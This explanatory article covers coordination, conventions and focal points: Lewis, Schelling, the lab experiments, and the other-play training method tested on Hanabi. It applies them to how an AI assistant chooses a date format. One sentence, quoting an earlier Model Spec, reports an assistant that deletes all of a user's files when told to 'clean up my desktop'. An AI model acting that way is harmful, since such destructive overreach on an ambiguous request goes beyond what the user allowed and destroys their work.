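# When AI assistants should follow human conventions and when they should choose their own solutions

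## What is the choice between a convention and a better solution?

AI assistants carry out tasks that people describe in ordinary language, and these descriptions leave gaps. To finish a task, the assistant has to fill the gaps, either with the option that the people concerned already use and expect or with another that it judges better. Since the 1960s, philosophers and game theorists have studied the underlying problem of how people settle on one way of doing something when several would work.

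Suppose a team writes its dates as DD/MM/YYYY, and a member asks an assistant for a spreadsheet of project deadlines without mentioning a date format. The assistant reasonably judges that YYYY-MM-DD would be better. When the team writes 03/04/2026, it means 3 April, but a reader in the United States would take it for March 4. Nobody would misread 2026-04-03. However, all the team's other files use DD/MM/YYYY, so the assistant has to choose between matching them and using the clearer format.

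### Coordination problems and conventions

Deciding how to write the dates is a coordination problem, in which each party does best by matching what the others do and there is more than one way to match. The American philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account in *Convention* (1969), drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling's studies of games in which the players want the same outcome. Lewis begins with eleven cases, most of them everyday. For example, two people who want to meet must each decide where to go, two rowers must keep the same stroke, and drivers on a winding two-lane road must keep to the same side. In these cases, picking the same option matters much more than which option people pick.

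Lewis describes the possible solutions as equilibria, which are combinations of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the right is one equilibrium, and everyone driving on the left is another. Lewis counts a situation as a coordination problem only if the parties' interests largely coincide and there are at least two equilibria in which each party would do worse by switching and nobody wishes that anyone else had switched. When only one such equilibrium exists, sensible people can usually find it by working out what is best. When there are two, a driver cannot work out which side the oncoming car will take by thinking harder about roads, and needs an expectation about what the other driver will do.

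A convention supplies that expectation. In Lewis's first definition, a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if, whenever the situation arises, everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided the others do, since the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity solves it. His hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, had one such convention. For some years the telephone service there cut off local calls after three minutes without warning, and it became the practice for the original caller to ring back while the other person waited. The opposite rule would have worked almost as well. Newcomers learned the practice from others or by experience.

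The team's date format fits the definition of a convention. Its members all write DD/MM/YYYY, expect each other to do so, and would rather keep to it than be the only one whose files look different. An assistant that joins their work is like a newcomer to Oberlin, except that the team may not have thought to tell it about the format.

Lewis later tightened the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out a fuller version, which adds that all this is common knowledge in the group (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) and that a different regularity would have worked if people had followed it instead. Every convention is therefore arbitrary in the sense that it could have been otherwise. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) repeats the stock example of greetings. Some groups shake hands, some bow, some kiss on the cheek, and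 any of these works once a group has settled on it.

The same paper describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view in philosophy, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have attacked nearly every part of it. One critic, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, imagines a social circle with a convention of sending a thank-you note after a dinner party, although few people still send one. Lewis has to deny that this is a convention, because his account requires nearly everyone to conform. The same problem arises in an office when a style guide prescribes DD/MM/YYYY and half the team ignores it. Lewis's stricter test is more useful for an assistant that has to predict what colleagues will do, since a rule that people ignore is poor evidence of what the next person will type.

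### When one option is better than the other

Left and right are equally good sides of the road until other drivers choose, but many conventions, such as date formats, involve options that differ in quality from the start. Lewis allows for this, requiring only that the alternatives be good enough that each person will do his part if the others do. He uses money as an example. A bulky or perishable medium of exchange is a bad one, but a trader who refuses what everyone else accepts is even worse off. A group can therefore knowingly keep an inferior convention, because nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

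This choice can be modeled as a game between the assistant and a colleague who will add rows to the spreadsheet. Each picks either the familiar date format or the better one without first seeing the other's choice. Each player receives 1 if both pick the familiar format, 1.2 if both pick the better one, and 0 if they pick differently, which leaves a column of mixed dates.

| | Colleague uses the familiar format | Colleague uses the better format |
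|---|---|---|
| Assistant uses the familiar format | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant uses the better format | 0 | 1.2 |

Both matches are equilibria, and both players would rather be in the one worth 1.2. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the colleague will use the better format at *p*. Choosing the better format then brings 1.2 × *p* on average, and choosing the familiar one brings 1 × (1 − *p*). The better format is the right choice only if

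1.2*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, *p* > 1/2.2, or about 45%.

This threshold is below 50%, so an assistant with no idea what the colleague will do, and so with *p* at 50%, should choose the better format, which averages 0.6 against 0.5. A convention reverses this by making *p* much lower. If the team has always written DD/MM/YYYY, and the chance that the colleague will switch unprompted is 5%, the better format averages 0.06 and the familiar one 0.95. A match on the better format would have to be worth more than 19 to change the answer. Sound arguments for YYYY-MM-DD make little difference while only the assistant has heard them, since raising the value of the better match from 1.2 to 1.5 lowers the threshold only to 40%.

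The 45% figure depends on these payoffs. In one of Lewis's tables, the more attractive option has a payoff of 3 if both players choose it and −26 for a player who chooses it alone, while the duller option has a payoff of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A player should then choose the more attractive option only if they are more than 90% confident that their partner will too. Date formats can have similar payoffs. If a payroll program misreads the new format and pays people on the wrong day, the payoff for choosing that format alone is far below 0.

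The threshold also rises if the familiar option works whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story that Lewis takes from Rousseau. Hunters who all stay together catch a stag and eat well, but any of them can leave and catch a rabbit alone. Colleagues who have moved to the new format may still be able to work perfectly well with DD/MM/YYYY. The familiar format is then worth 1 for certain, and the better one is worth choosing only if the chance that colleagues have moved to it is above 1/1.2, or about 83%.

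The assistant has to estimate how much better its option would be for the people using it and how likely they are to adopt it. The second estimate is usually harder. People can often predict what even strangers will choose by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. But an AI system that has practised only with copies of itself, a method called self-play, may have learned to expect habits that no person has.

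### Ambiguous and silent instructions

The request for a spreadsheet is underspecified, which means that the assistant must decide something the instruction leaves open. Some underspecified instructions are ambiguous, meaning that they have several readings. If the user had asked for "the standard date format", that could have meant the team's standard or an international one. Others, like the original request, give no guidance on the point. OpenAI (2025) gives a more harmful case of ambiguity in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. A user says "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files.

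An ambiguous request has a few possible meanings, and the user usually meant one of them. If the request doesn't mention a format at all, the user often had none in mind, so the assistant has to look for evidence in the team's earlier files, the country where the team works, or the program that will open the spreadsheet. A user who doesn't specify a format may still care about it. The philosopher Tyler Burge, in an objection to Lewis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagines an isolated society whose members believe that their language is the only possible one. They follow a convention without knowing that it has alternatives. Similarly, a user may leave out the date format because they have never considered another way to write a date, and that user may be the most surprised to see it change.

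Both kinds of gap give the assistant the same four responses:

- follow the convention, and write DD/MM/YYYY;
- choose its own option, and write YYYY-MM-DD;
- ask which format the user wants before it builds the sheet;
- act and say what it assumed, for instance by building the sheet and adding a line that the dates follow the team's earlier files.

The table above covers two of the assistant's options, following the convention and choosing its own solution. The assistant can also ask the user, which replaces the guess with an agreement. Lewis regards agreement as an especially effective source of matching expectations, but notes that people do without it when they cannot communicate, or when communicating is more trouble than the improved chance of a match is worth. A question about dates may not be worth interrupting the user. Whichever format it guesses, the assistant can also say what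 it assumed, which makes a wrong guess less harmful because the user can correct the column before anyone builds on it.

Developers have begun to write guidance on these choices. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) asks for "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", which is the silent case. The new Spec also warns of two risks, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, and a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. An assistant that changes the date format without telling the user runs the second risk on a very small scale.

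Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should preferably ask or disclose their assumption, rather than decide silently, when a matter is unclear or sensitive or an action is costly, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026). One of the Spec's examples is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed. The Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect it, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

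### Who has to match the assistant's output

The game above has one partner, but many people use a spreadsheet. The user who asked for it is the easiest to coordinate with, because they can answer a question or read a note. If the assistant explains its choice only in the chat, colleagues who receive the file won't see the explanation, and the next one to add a row will fill it in the usual way.

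Departing from a convention is riskier when more people have to switch. Lewis imagines a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but who keeps whatever he receives if even one does not. Lewis would keep his $10. Even with only five colleagues, if each independently has a 95% chance of adopting the new format, the chance that all five adopt it is only 77%, below the 83% required in the stag-hunt version of the game.

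Later readers, such as an auditor who opens the file in two years, only have to understand the dates, not add rows. They may have nobody to ask, so YYYY-MM-DD is better for them, especially if they come from another country. Other software copes worst with an unexpected format. An import script written for DD/MM/YYYY may reject 2026-04-03 or store it as meaningless text, and explaining the format won't help. But software is predictable, because *p* is in effect 0 or 1, and the assistant can often find out which by reading the script or running a test.

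Sometimes one file can suit several of these parties. Spreadsheet programs generally store a date as a number and display it in whatever format the user selects, so the assistant can show the team DD/MM/YYYY and the dates will still sort correctly. A plain text export stores each date only as it is written, so the assistant has to pick one format for everybody.

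## How do people agree without communicating?

Two people who cannot communicate and have no convention to follow can still often make the same choice. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that they do this by finding a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them. Many writers now call this a Schelling point. How much an option stands out (its salience) depends on who is looking, so each person has to consider what the other will notice.

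### Schelling's meeting in New York

Schelling asked a group of students to imagine having to meet a stranger in New York City, with no agreed time or place and no way to get in touch. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A library or a bar would have served just as well, but Grand Central had a tradition as a meeting place, and a student could expect the stranger to know that. Schelling compared the search for an answer to finding a key: "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the ..." (quoted in Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*).

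He thought that the same process could settle conflicts. Suppose two army commanders each want to halt their advance without a damaging fight but cannot negotiate. A river is an obvious place to stop, even if it leaves one side with less territory. That side accepts the river because no other line is as obvious to both.

Schelling's survey shows that people's answers can cluster on one option out of thousands. In another of his questions, two people each claimed part of $100 and received what they had claimed only if the claims added up to $100 or less. Of 40 respondents, 36 claimed exactly $50. But these were informal trials with small groups and no comparison group. Some students may have written "Grand Central" because it was the first place in New York that came to mind, without thinking about the stranger. Some of those who claimed $50 may have done so only because they thought an equal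 split was fair. To separate these explanations from coordination, an experimenter has to ask the same question of similar people who have no reason to match each other's answers.

### Measuring agreement

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked one group to answer a set of questions however they liked, and offered another group money for matching an unseen partner's answers to the same questions. Answers clustered much more closely in the second group, so people trying to match were doing more than naming the first thing they thought of. According to Isoni and colleagues, later experimenters have widely replicated the finding that people are good at matching when every match pays the same.

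The share of people who give the most popular answer is not the same as the chance that two of them match. Experimenters therefore use a coordination index, the probability that two different people drawn at random from the group made the same choice:

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here *n* is the number of people and *m_j* is the number who chose option *j*. There are *n*(*n* − 1) ways to draw one person and then another, and in *m_j*(*m_j* − 1) of them both people chose option *j*. Adding over all options gives the number of draws that match.

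With more options, matching by luck is harder. The normalised index corrects for this by multiplying CI by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1. For ten people and two options, the possible results include these:

| Split | Coordination index | Normalised index |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 9–1 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 7–3 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| 6–4 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 5–5 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

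The calculation is (9 × 8 + 1 × 0)/90 = 0.8 for the 9–1 split and (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/90, or about 0.47, for the 6–4 split. Two people from the 6–4 group are therefore slightly less likely to match than two people tossing coins, even though a majority of the group chose the same option. Random choice still scores 1 on average, because a few lopsided groups make up for the many even ones. The highest possible score equals the number of options, so a score of 1.6 means that 80% of pairs match when there are two options, but only 32% when there are five.

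### Guessing what a partner will do, or finding a rule for both

Researchers have two main explanations of how people find focal points. Cognitive hierarchy theory ranks players by how many steps ahead they think. Players at the bottom don't consider their partner and pick whatever appeals to them or comes to mind first. Mehta and colleagues called the pull of such an option primary salience. A player one step up expects a partner of this kind and chooses what most such people would pick, which gives that option secondary salience. Players at each further step also try to predict a less reflective partner, so if unreflective picks lean towards one option, players at every level end up favouring it.

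In team reasoning, a player asks which rule would serve both players if both followed it, and then follows that rule. "Choose your favourite" is a poor rule because favourites differ. "Choose the odd one out" works well if both players can see that exactly one option is odd. A player using team reasoning can therefore choose an option that hardly anybody would pick spontaneously.

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested the two theories using three instructions. Under "pick", participants chose any option from a list. Under "guess", they guessed what someone had picked. Under "coordinate", they tried to choose the same option as a partner who was also trying to match. If people coordinate by predicting what an unreflective partner would choose, their choices under "coordinate" should closely resemble their guesses. A large difference suggests that they are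 following a rule instead.

The paper's two experiments gave opposite results. In the Netherlands, one list consisted of Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Mannheim, the only non-capital, received 17% of the guesses, fewer than chance would give it, but 44% of participants chose it when they were trying to coordinate. Team reasoning explains this much better than cognitive hierarchy theory does. In England, one list consisted of Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Calais was the only non-capital, but Paris received 51% of guesses and 61% of coordination choices, as cognitive hierarchy theory predicts. Both the lists and the participants differed, so this comparison cannot show that Dutch and English people reason differently.

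The more sophisticated reasoning did not lead to more agreement. If 44% of a large group choose Mannheim and the rest spread evenly over the other four cities, about 27% of pairs match, compared with 20% if everyone chooses at random. If 61% choose Paris, 41% of pairs match under the same assumption. An uneven spread over the other cities would raise either figure somewhat.

Bardsley and colleagues reported that most people in each place found a focal point in the same way, which suggested that they could also tell which way of reasoning the situation called for. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) were less optimistic in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. They suspected that famous options distract people from an odd one out they could otherwise have used, and they tested this by varying fame and oddness separately.

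In one experiment, undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, chose from two American presidents and one Chinese city, and earned $5 if they matched an anonymous partner. Each participant shuffled the cards showing the options before reading them, so partners couldn't coordinate by choosing the first one. Other participants had to either guess what someone had picked or find the option that was different from the rest, which was the Chinese city.

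| Options | Guessed the city | Chose the city to coordinate | Found the city when asked for the different one | Normalised index when coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% | 1.41 |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 76% | 74% | 94% | 1.75 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% | 1.03 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% | 0.98 |

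When the options were two obscure presidents and Tianjin, most people coordinated by choosing Tianjin, the odd one out. When Lincoln and Washington replaced the obscure presidents, agreement fell to the level of chance, whichever city was on the list. People could still identify the odd one out, since 92% picked Shanghai when asked for it, but they didn't use it to coordinate. Two famous presidents give players good reasons to expect different choices, and Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that people then fall back on predicting what others will find salient, even when this can't tell them which option to choose.

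Even in the relatively successful group, two people trying to coordinate on Buchanan, Pierce or Tianjin matched only 47% of the time (an index of 1.41 with three options). The participants were all business students at one university, so they probably shared more knowledge of what is famous than two strangers would.

Some coordination also has a simpler explanation. A player who expects the partner to choose at random should take whichever option has the largest reward for a match, just as an assistant with no idea what its colleague will do should choose the better date format. If both players reason this way, they match without thinking about focal points. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) designed new games in which this explanation and team reasoning make different predictions, and the results were inconsistent with the simpler explanation.

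### When the players want different matches

In all these games each player earned the same from any match. Schelling expected focal points to work even when the players prefer different matches, because failing to match is worse for both. "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal", he wrote, in a passage that Sitzia and Zheng (2019) discuss in *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points*. His informal trials seemed to support him. In one heads-or-tails question, matching on heads paid player A more and matching on tails paid player B more, but 16 of the 22 people in A's position and 15 of the 22 in B's still chose heads.

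*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested this with money. Two players chose between options labelled X and Y, and earned money only if they chose the same one. X stood out slightly, perhaps because it comes first. The experimenters then made the payoffs unequal, so that matching on one option paid the first player more and matching on the other paid the second player more. The player who earned less from a match always received $5.

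| Larger payoff from a match | Players who chose X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 (equal) | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $6.00 | 48% | 46% |
| $10.00 | 48% | 47% |

Two players tossing coins would match 50% of the time. A ten-cent difference in payoffs moved people from well above that rate to well below it. Following the label would have cost the less favoured player only ten cents, while failing to match cost both players at least $5.

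Players failed to match for different reasons depending on the size of the payoff difference. When it was ten cents, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than their partners did, so many pairs failed to match out of something like politeness. Sitzia and Zheng call this the "after you" effect. At $6 and $10, most players in both positions chose the option that would pay them more if they matched. Crawford and colleagues explain these patterns with a level-k model, a close relative of cognitive hierarchy theory in which each player thinks one step further than they expect their partner to think. Players give way if they expect their partner to go for the larger payoff, and go for it themselves if they expect their partner to give way, so two players who stop at the same step choose different options.

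*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) compared small payoffs with large ones in a similar experiment. Larger stakes led more players to coordinate on the option with the salient label when both earned the same from a match, but did not change the rate of matching when the payoffs were unequal.

Some of these players may have been distracted rather than selfish. Sitzia and Zheng suspect that unequal payoffs draw attention away from the label, so they compared individuals with groups of two, in which at least one member is more likely to spot the solution. In one game, players had to choose the same slice of a pie with one red slice and two white ones. Groups coordinated better than individuals when every match paid the same or the payoffs differed only slightly, but they had no consistent advantage when the differences were larger. This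 fits the idea that people with a small conflict of interest would follow the cue if they noticed it, while people with a large one try to get the match they prefer.

### When one option is slightly better for everyone

The X and Y players wanted different things, but in the date-format game the assistant and its colleague both do best if they match on the better format. People usually do well in this kind of game. Isoni and colleagues describe experiments in which one match paid the two players 7 and 6, and the other paid both the same amount, less than 6. The overwhelming majority chose the match that was better for both, without needing a label to mark it.

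The result was much weaker when the second match paid 6 to each player. The first match was then better for one player and no worse for the other, so neither had a reason to avoid it. Only 60% of players in each position chose it, so two players would match 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if they chose at random. An option that is better overall is therefore a reliable focal point only if each person gains from it.

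Even then, both players must know that they gain. In a laboratory, the experimenter shows both players the payoffs. An assistant that values YYYY-MM-DD at 1.2 has only its own estimate, and a colleague who finds DD/MM/YYYY easier to read would give that format the higher value. They then have a small conflict of interest, much like the players with ten cents at stake. Both still want to match, but each prefers a different format.

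The better format also competes with other focal points. Schelling counted precedent among the things that make an option stand out, and a team's earlier files are a precedent. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1992 bargaining experiment in which Mehta, Starmer and Sugden set two focal points against each other. Two players held four aces between them, worth £10 only as a set, and each separately wrote down a claim. If the claims added up to more than £10, neither got anything. When each player held two aces, 95% claimed £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, they could split the money equally or in proportion to the aces, and only about half of players claimed £5. A third of those with one ace claimed £2.50. Of those with three aces, 12% claimed £7.50 and 24% claimed £6, a round number between the two solutions that left both players with nothing if the partner claimed £5.

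Colleagues may also choose different date formats, some using the team's usual one and others the international standard. Either is a sensible guess at what everyone would expect, and an assistant that knows the standard well may overestimate how much it stands out to the team.

Sitzia and Zheng retell a puzzle by the economist Michael Bacharach in which a player must allow for what the partner may have missed. Two players each secretly mark one of 20 wooden blocks, and they succeed if they mark the same one. Two blocks are red and 18 are yellow. On close inspection, one yellow block has a wavy grain, while all the other blocks have a straight one. A player who notices the wavy grain has found the only unique block, but the partner may not have noticed it. Suppose a partner who notices the grain marks that block, and a partner who doesn't marks one of the two red blocks at random. If the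 partner notices with probability *p*, marking the wavy block produces a match with probability *p*, and marking a red block produces one with probability (1 − *p*)/2. The wavy block is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above one third.

An assistant is often in the position of the player who has noticed the grain. It may have read a style guide on the shared drive that nobody on the team has opened, or know an argument for YYYY-MM-DD that none of them has heard. Different things may also stand out to language models than to people from the start. Researchers have tested this by giving models the same kinds of question.

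A short message can do more than any of these cues. In a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, which Isoni and colleagues also describe, one possible match paid the first player 600 points and the second 200, and the other paid the reverse. Pairs reached the first player's preferred match 19% of the time. This rose to 62% when the first player chose before the second, even though the second did not learn what the choice was, and to 96% when the first player could instead send a non-binding message about which option they would choose.

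## What is other-play, and what problem does it solve?

Schelling's students could settle on Grand Central because each knew that other people meet there. An AI system trained by self-play has no such knowledge of strangers, yet it may later have to work with people or with systems that other developers trained. Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for working with a new partner without any shared training or practice. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed other-play as a training method for this task in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. It changes self-play so that an agent cannot benefit from arbitrary habits that only its training partner shares.

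### Why self-play breaks ties arbitrarily

In self-play, one learning program controls every player in a game. Over many rounds, it adjusts its policy, the rule by which a player chooses an action from what it has seen so far, to favor actions that earned more reward. This method produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. It suits such games because, as *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) explains, equilibria are interchangeable when two players have strictly opposed interests. A player can follow its half of one equilibrium against an opponent who follows half of another and do no worse, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds.

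Cooperative games lack this property. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe robots that meet head-on and can avoid a collision by swerving or slowing down. If both swerve to their right, or both to their left, they pass safely. At the start of training, nothing favours either side. If a few early random moves happen to succeed more often on the right, both copies start to swerve right slightly more often, which makes swerving right even more successful. Another run with different random numbers can end on the left in the same way. Each robot coordinates perfectly with its own copy, but robots from separate runs crash half the time.

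A self-play score cannot reveal this problem, because the agent is playing with a copy of itself that has the same habits. Researchers therefore also measure cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues treat it as an easy first check, since agents that fail with others trained by the same method are unlikely to do well with people.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they earn its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they earn nothing.

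An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, rather than the tenth, which gives 0.9, because two copies of the agent can always match. Chance in the training run determines which of the nine it learns, so two agents from separate runs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever. When Hu and colleagues trained 30 agents with each method, the self-play agents earned 1 with their own copies but failed with one another, while the other-play agents earned 0.9 in both tests.

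The tenth lever is a good choice because it is the only one with its payoff. Even if it paid only 0.12, choosing it would still be better than a one-in-nine chance of earning 1. The Dutch participants who coordinated on Mannheim used a similar rule, but they had to know which cities were capitals. Players in the lever game can identify the tenth lever from the payoffs alone.

As with the date formats, the right choice depends on the partner. A self-play agent never pulls the 0.9 lever, so it earns nothing with a partner that does. Suppose that a share *q* of possible partners pull the 0.9 lever and the rest pull one of the other nine at random. Pulling the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9*q* on average, and pulling any other lever earns (1 − *q*)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better when *q* is above about 11%.

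Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to do well with existing self-play agents would learn to pull the levers that give a reward of 1. Other-play is instead meant for situations where developers can agree on a training method in advance but cannot agree on a lever.

### Symmetries and the two objectives

Hu and colleagues make "the only one of its kind" precise by describing a game by its states, the players' actions and observations, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the players' shared reward. A symmetry is a one-to-one relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves all the probabilities and rewards unchanged. In their example, a robot can move up, down, left or right in a room with its goal in the middle. Flipping the map upside down and swapping "up" with "down" is a symmetry, because the task stays the same. Flipping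 only the map is not, because "up" would then move the robot the wrong way.

In the lever game, every reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, so there are 362,880 symmetries. None of them moves the 0.9 lever, because that would change the rewards.

A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If the policy is "pull lever 3" and the symmetry φ sends lever 3 to lever 7, the relabelled policy φ(π) is "pull lever 7". Let π¹ and π² be the policies of the two players, and let *J* be the average reward they earn together. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that achieves

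max *J*(π¹, π²),

whereas other-play looks for the pair that achieves

max E_φ *J*(π¹, φ(π²)),

where E_φ is the average over all the game's symmetries, each equally likely. In other words, the first player has to do well with a partner whose policy has gone through a random relabelling.

If both players' policy is "pull lever 3", it scores 1 under the self-play objective. Under the other-play objective, φ sends the partner to each of the nine equal levers equally often, so the same policy scores 1/9 on average. Pulling the 0.9 lever scores 0.9 under both objectives, so it is the other-play solution.

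A small game from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, adds a penalty for failing to match. Both players receive the payoff shown:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Player chooses B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Player chooses C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

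A and B are like swerving right and left, and C is like slowing down. Self-play settles on A or B and earns 2. Swapping A with B is a symmetry, so under other-play, policies that choose A or B earn 2 half the time and −2 the other half, averaging 0. C earns 1 under either labelling, so other-play chooses C.

### Why other-play is the best method when nothing has a name

Suppose two developers each train an agent for the same game but have no shared names for its states and actions. One developer's lever 3 may be the other's lever 8. Hu and colleagues argue that other-play is then the best training method the two could agree on.

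Their argument starts from the fact that relabelling both players' policies in the same way leaves the reward unchanged, because the game is the same under the new names. Applying one random symmetry after another also produces a random symmetry. Together, these facts mean that relabelling only the second player, as in the formula above, gives the same average reward as relabelling the two players separately. A policy's other-play score is therefore the average reward two agents would get if each followed its own randomly relabelled version of that policy.

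The two developers share no names for the levers, so no training method can favour lever 3 over lever 8. A method that produces one relabelled version of a policy must be equally likely to produce any other. Other-play finds the policy that does best under this restriction. If one developer uses other-play, the other cannot gain by using something else. Hu and colleagues call this a meta-equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium between training methods rather than moves in the game. They argue that no other meta-equilibrium has a higher payoff.

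To train an agent this way, a developer can have the program draw a separate random relabelling for each agent at the start of each practice game, instead of calculating the average over every symmetry. Each agent then sees and acts in its own relabelled version of the game. The relabellings have to be separate because, if both agents had the same one, lever 3 would be the same lever for both and "pull lever 3" would still work. With separate relabellings, one agent's lever 3 is usually a different lever to its partner, so the habit stops working. The rest of the training does not change, so developers can add other-play to any self-play algorithm.

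### The test on Hanabi

Players in the lever game cannot communicate, so Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game that Bard and colleagues had proposed as a challenge for AI. Each of the two to five players sees everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25.

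On each turn, a player does one of the following:

- give a hint, by naming a colour or number and pointing out every card in another player's hand that matches it, which uses up one of the team's eight information tokens;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which joins its stack if it is the next one needed, and otherwise goes to the discard pile and costs the team one of its three lives.

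A team that loses all three lives scores zero.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the number of every card they need to play. Hints therefore have to convey more than their literal meaning. Even first-time players will point out a card to suggest that their partner play it, and the partner will play it without knowing exactly what it is. Self-play agents also give hints extra meanings, but these can be anything that happened to work during training.

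In Hanabi, swapping the colours doesn't change the game, which gives 120 symmetries, but the numbers can't be swapped because cards must be played in order. Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time the strongest learning method for Hanabi, and trained 12 agents with each of four variants. The agents differed in network design and random starting point. Two of the variants also trained agents to predict whether each card was playable, discardable or unknown.

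| Training method | Score with its own copy | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The baseline agents played almost perfectly with copies of themselves but scored almost nothing with one another. Other-play raised their cross-play score to 15.32 while barely lowering their self-play score. But the prediction task alone raised the cross-play score slightly more, to 17.65, so broken colour symmetries were only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards. Using both methods gave the best cross-play score, 22.07.

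To see what had gone wrong in the baseline, the researchers looked at how agents responded to each hint. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play removes such codes by relabelling the colours, so that one agent's blue may be another's red, but it leaves other codes in place. One other-play agent, the worst partner in its group, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That rule survives because it treats all colours alike, and Hu and colleagues did not relabel the card positions.

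### Playing Hanabi with people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play bot and one with a leading self-play bot, in random order and without knowing anything about either. Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each bot, so neither bot had easier cards.

People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three, a result that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004). Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and in 85% with the self-play bot. The averages include points from those games, which would have scored zero under the published rules. With those zeros, the averages would have been at most 13.75 for the other-play bot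 and 3.75 for the self-play bot.

This was a small, preliminary test. Hu and colleagues downloaded the self-play bot from an earlier project instead of training it alongside their own, so other differences in training may explain some of the gap. They also mention that a hand-coded bot from 2017, designed to play well with people, averaged about 15 points, roughly the same as other-play.

Cross-play scores can also be a poor guide to how well a bot will play with people. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but less than half that with people. Agents with the same design and training may learn similar habits that people don't share.

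### Avoiding arbitrary conventions without adopting human ones

Other-play stops an agent from relying on names that a stranger might not share, but the agent learns nothing about people, who often rely on those names. Hu and colleagues note that focal points like Schelling's usually come from labels that have meaning because of a shared background, and their setting excludes such labels. If all the meeting places in New York are equally good, a random relabelling can swap Grand Central with any other, so an other-play agent has no reason to prefer it. The agent would also choose between heads and tails at random, while most of Schelling's respondents chose heads. Two people looking at a row of levers might both pull the first one and earn 1, which other-play agents could do only by luck.

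For example, suppose an assistant is writing dates for strangers and knows only that some put the day first and others the month. DD/MM/YYYY and MM/DD/YYYY are then roughly interchangeable, like two of the levers that pay 1. YYYY-MM-DD has no such counterpart, like the 0.9 lever, so it is a sensible choice even if everyone finds it slightly less convenient. But if the assistant is writing for a team whose files all use DD/MM/YYYY, it should use that format too. A method that still treats DD/MM/YYYY and MM/DD/YYYY as interchangeable ignores the team's history.

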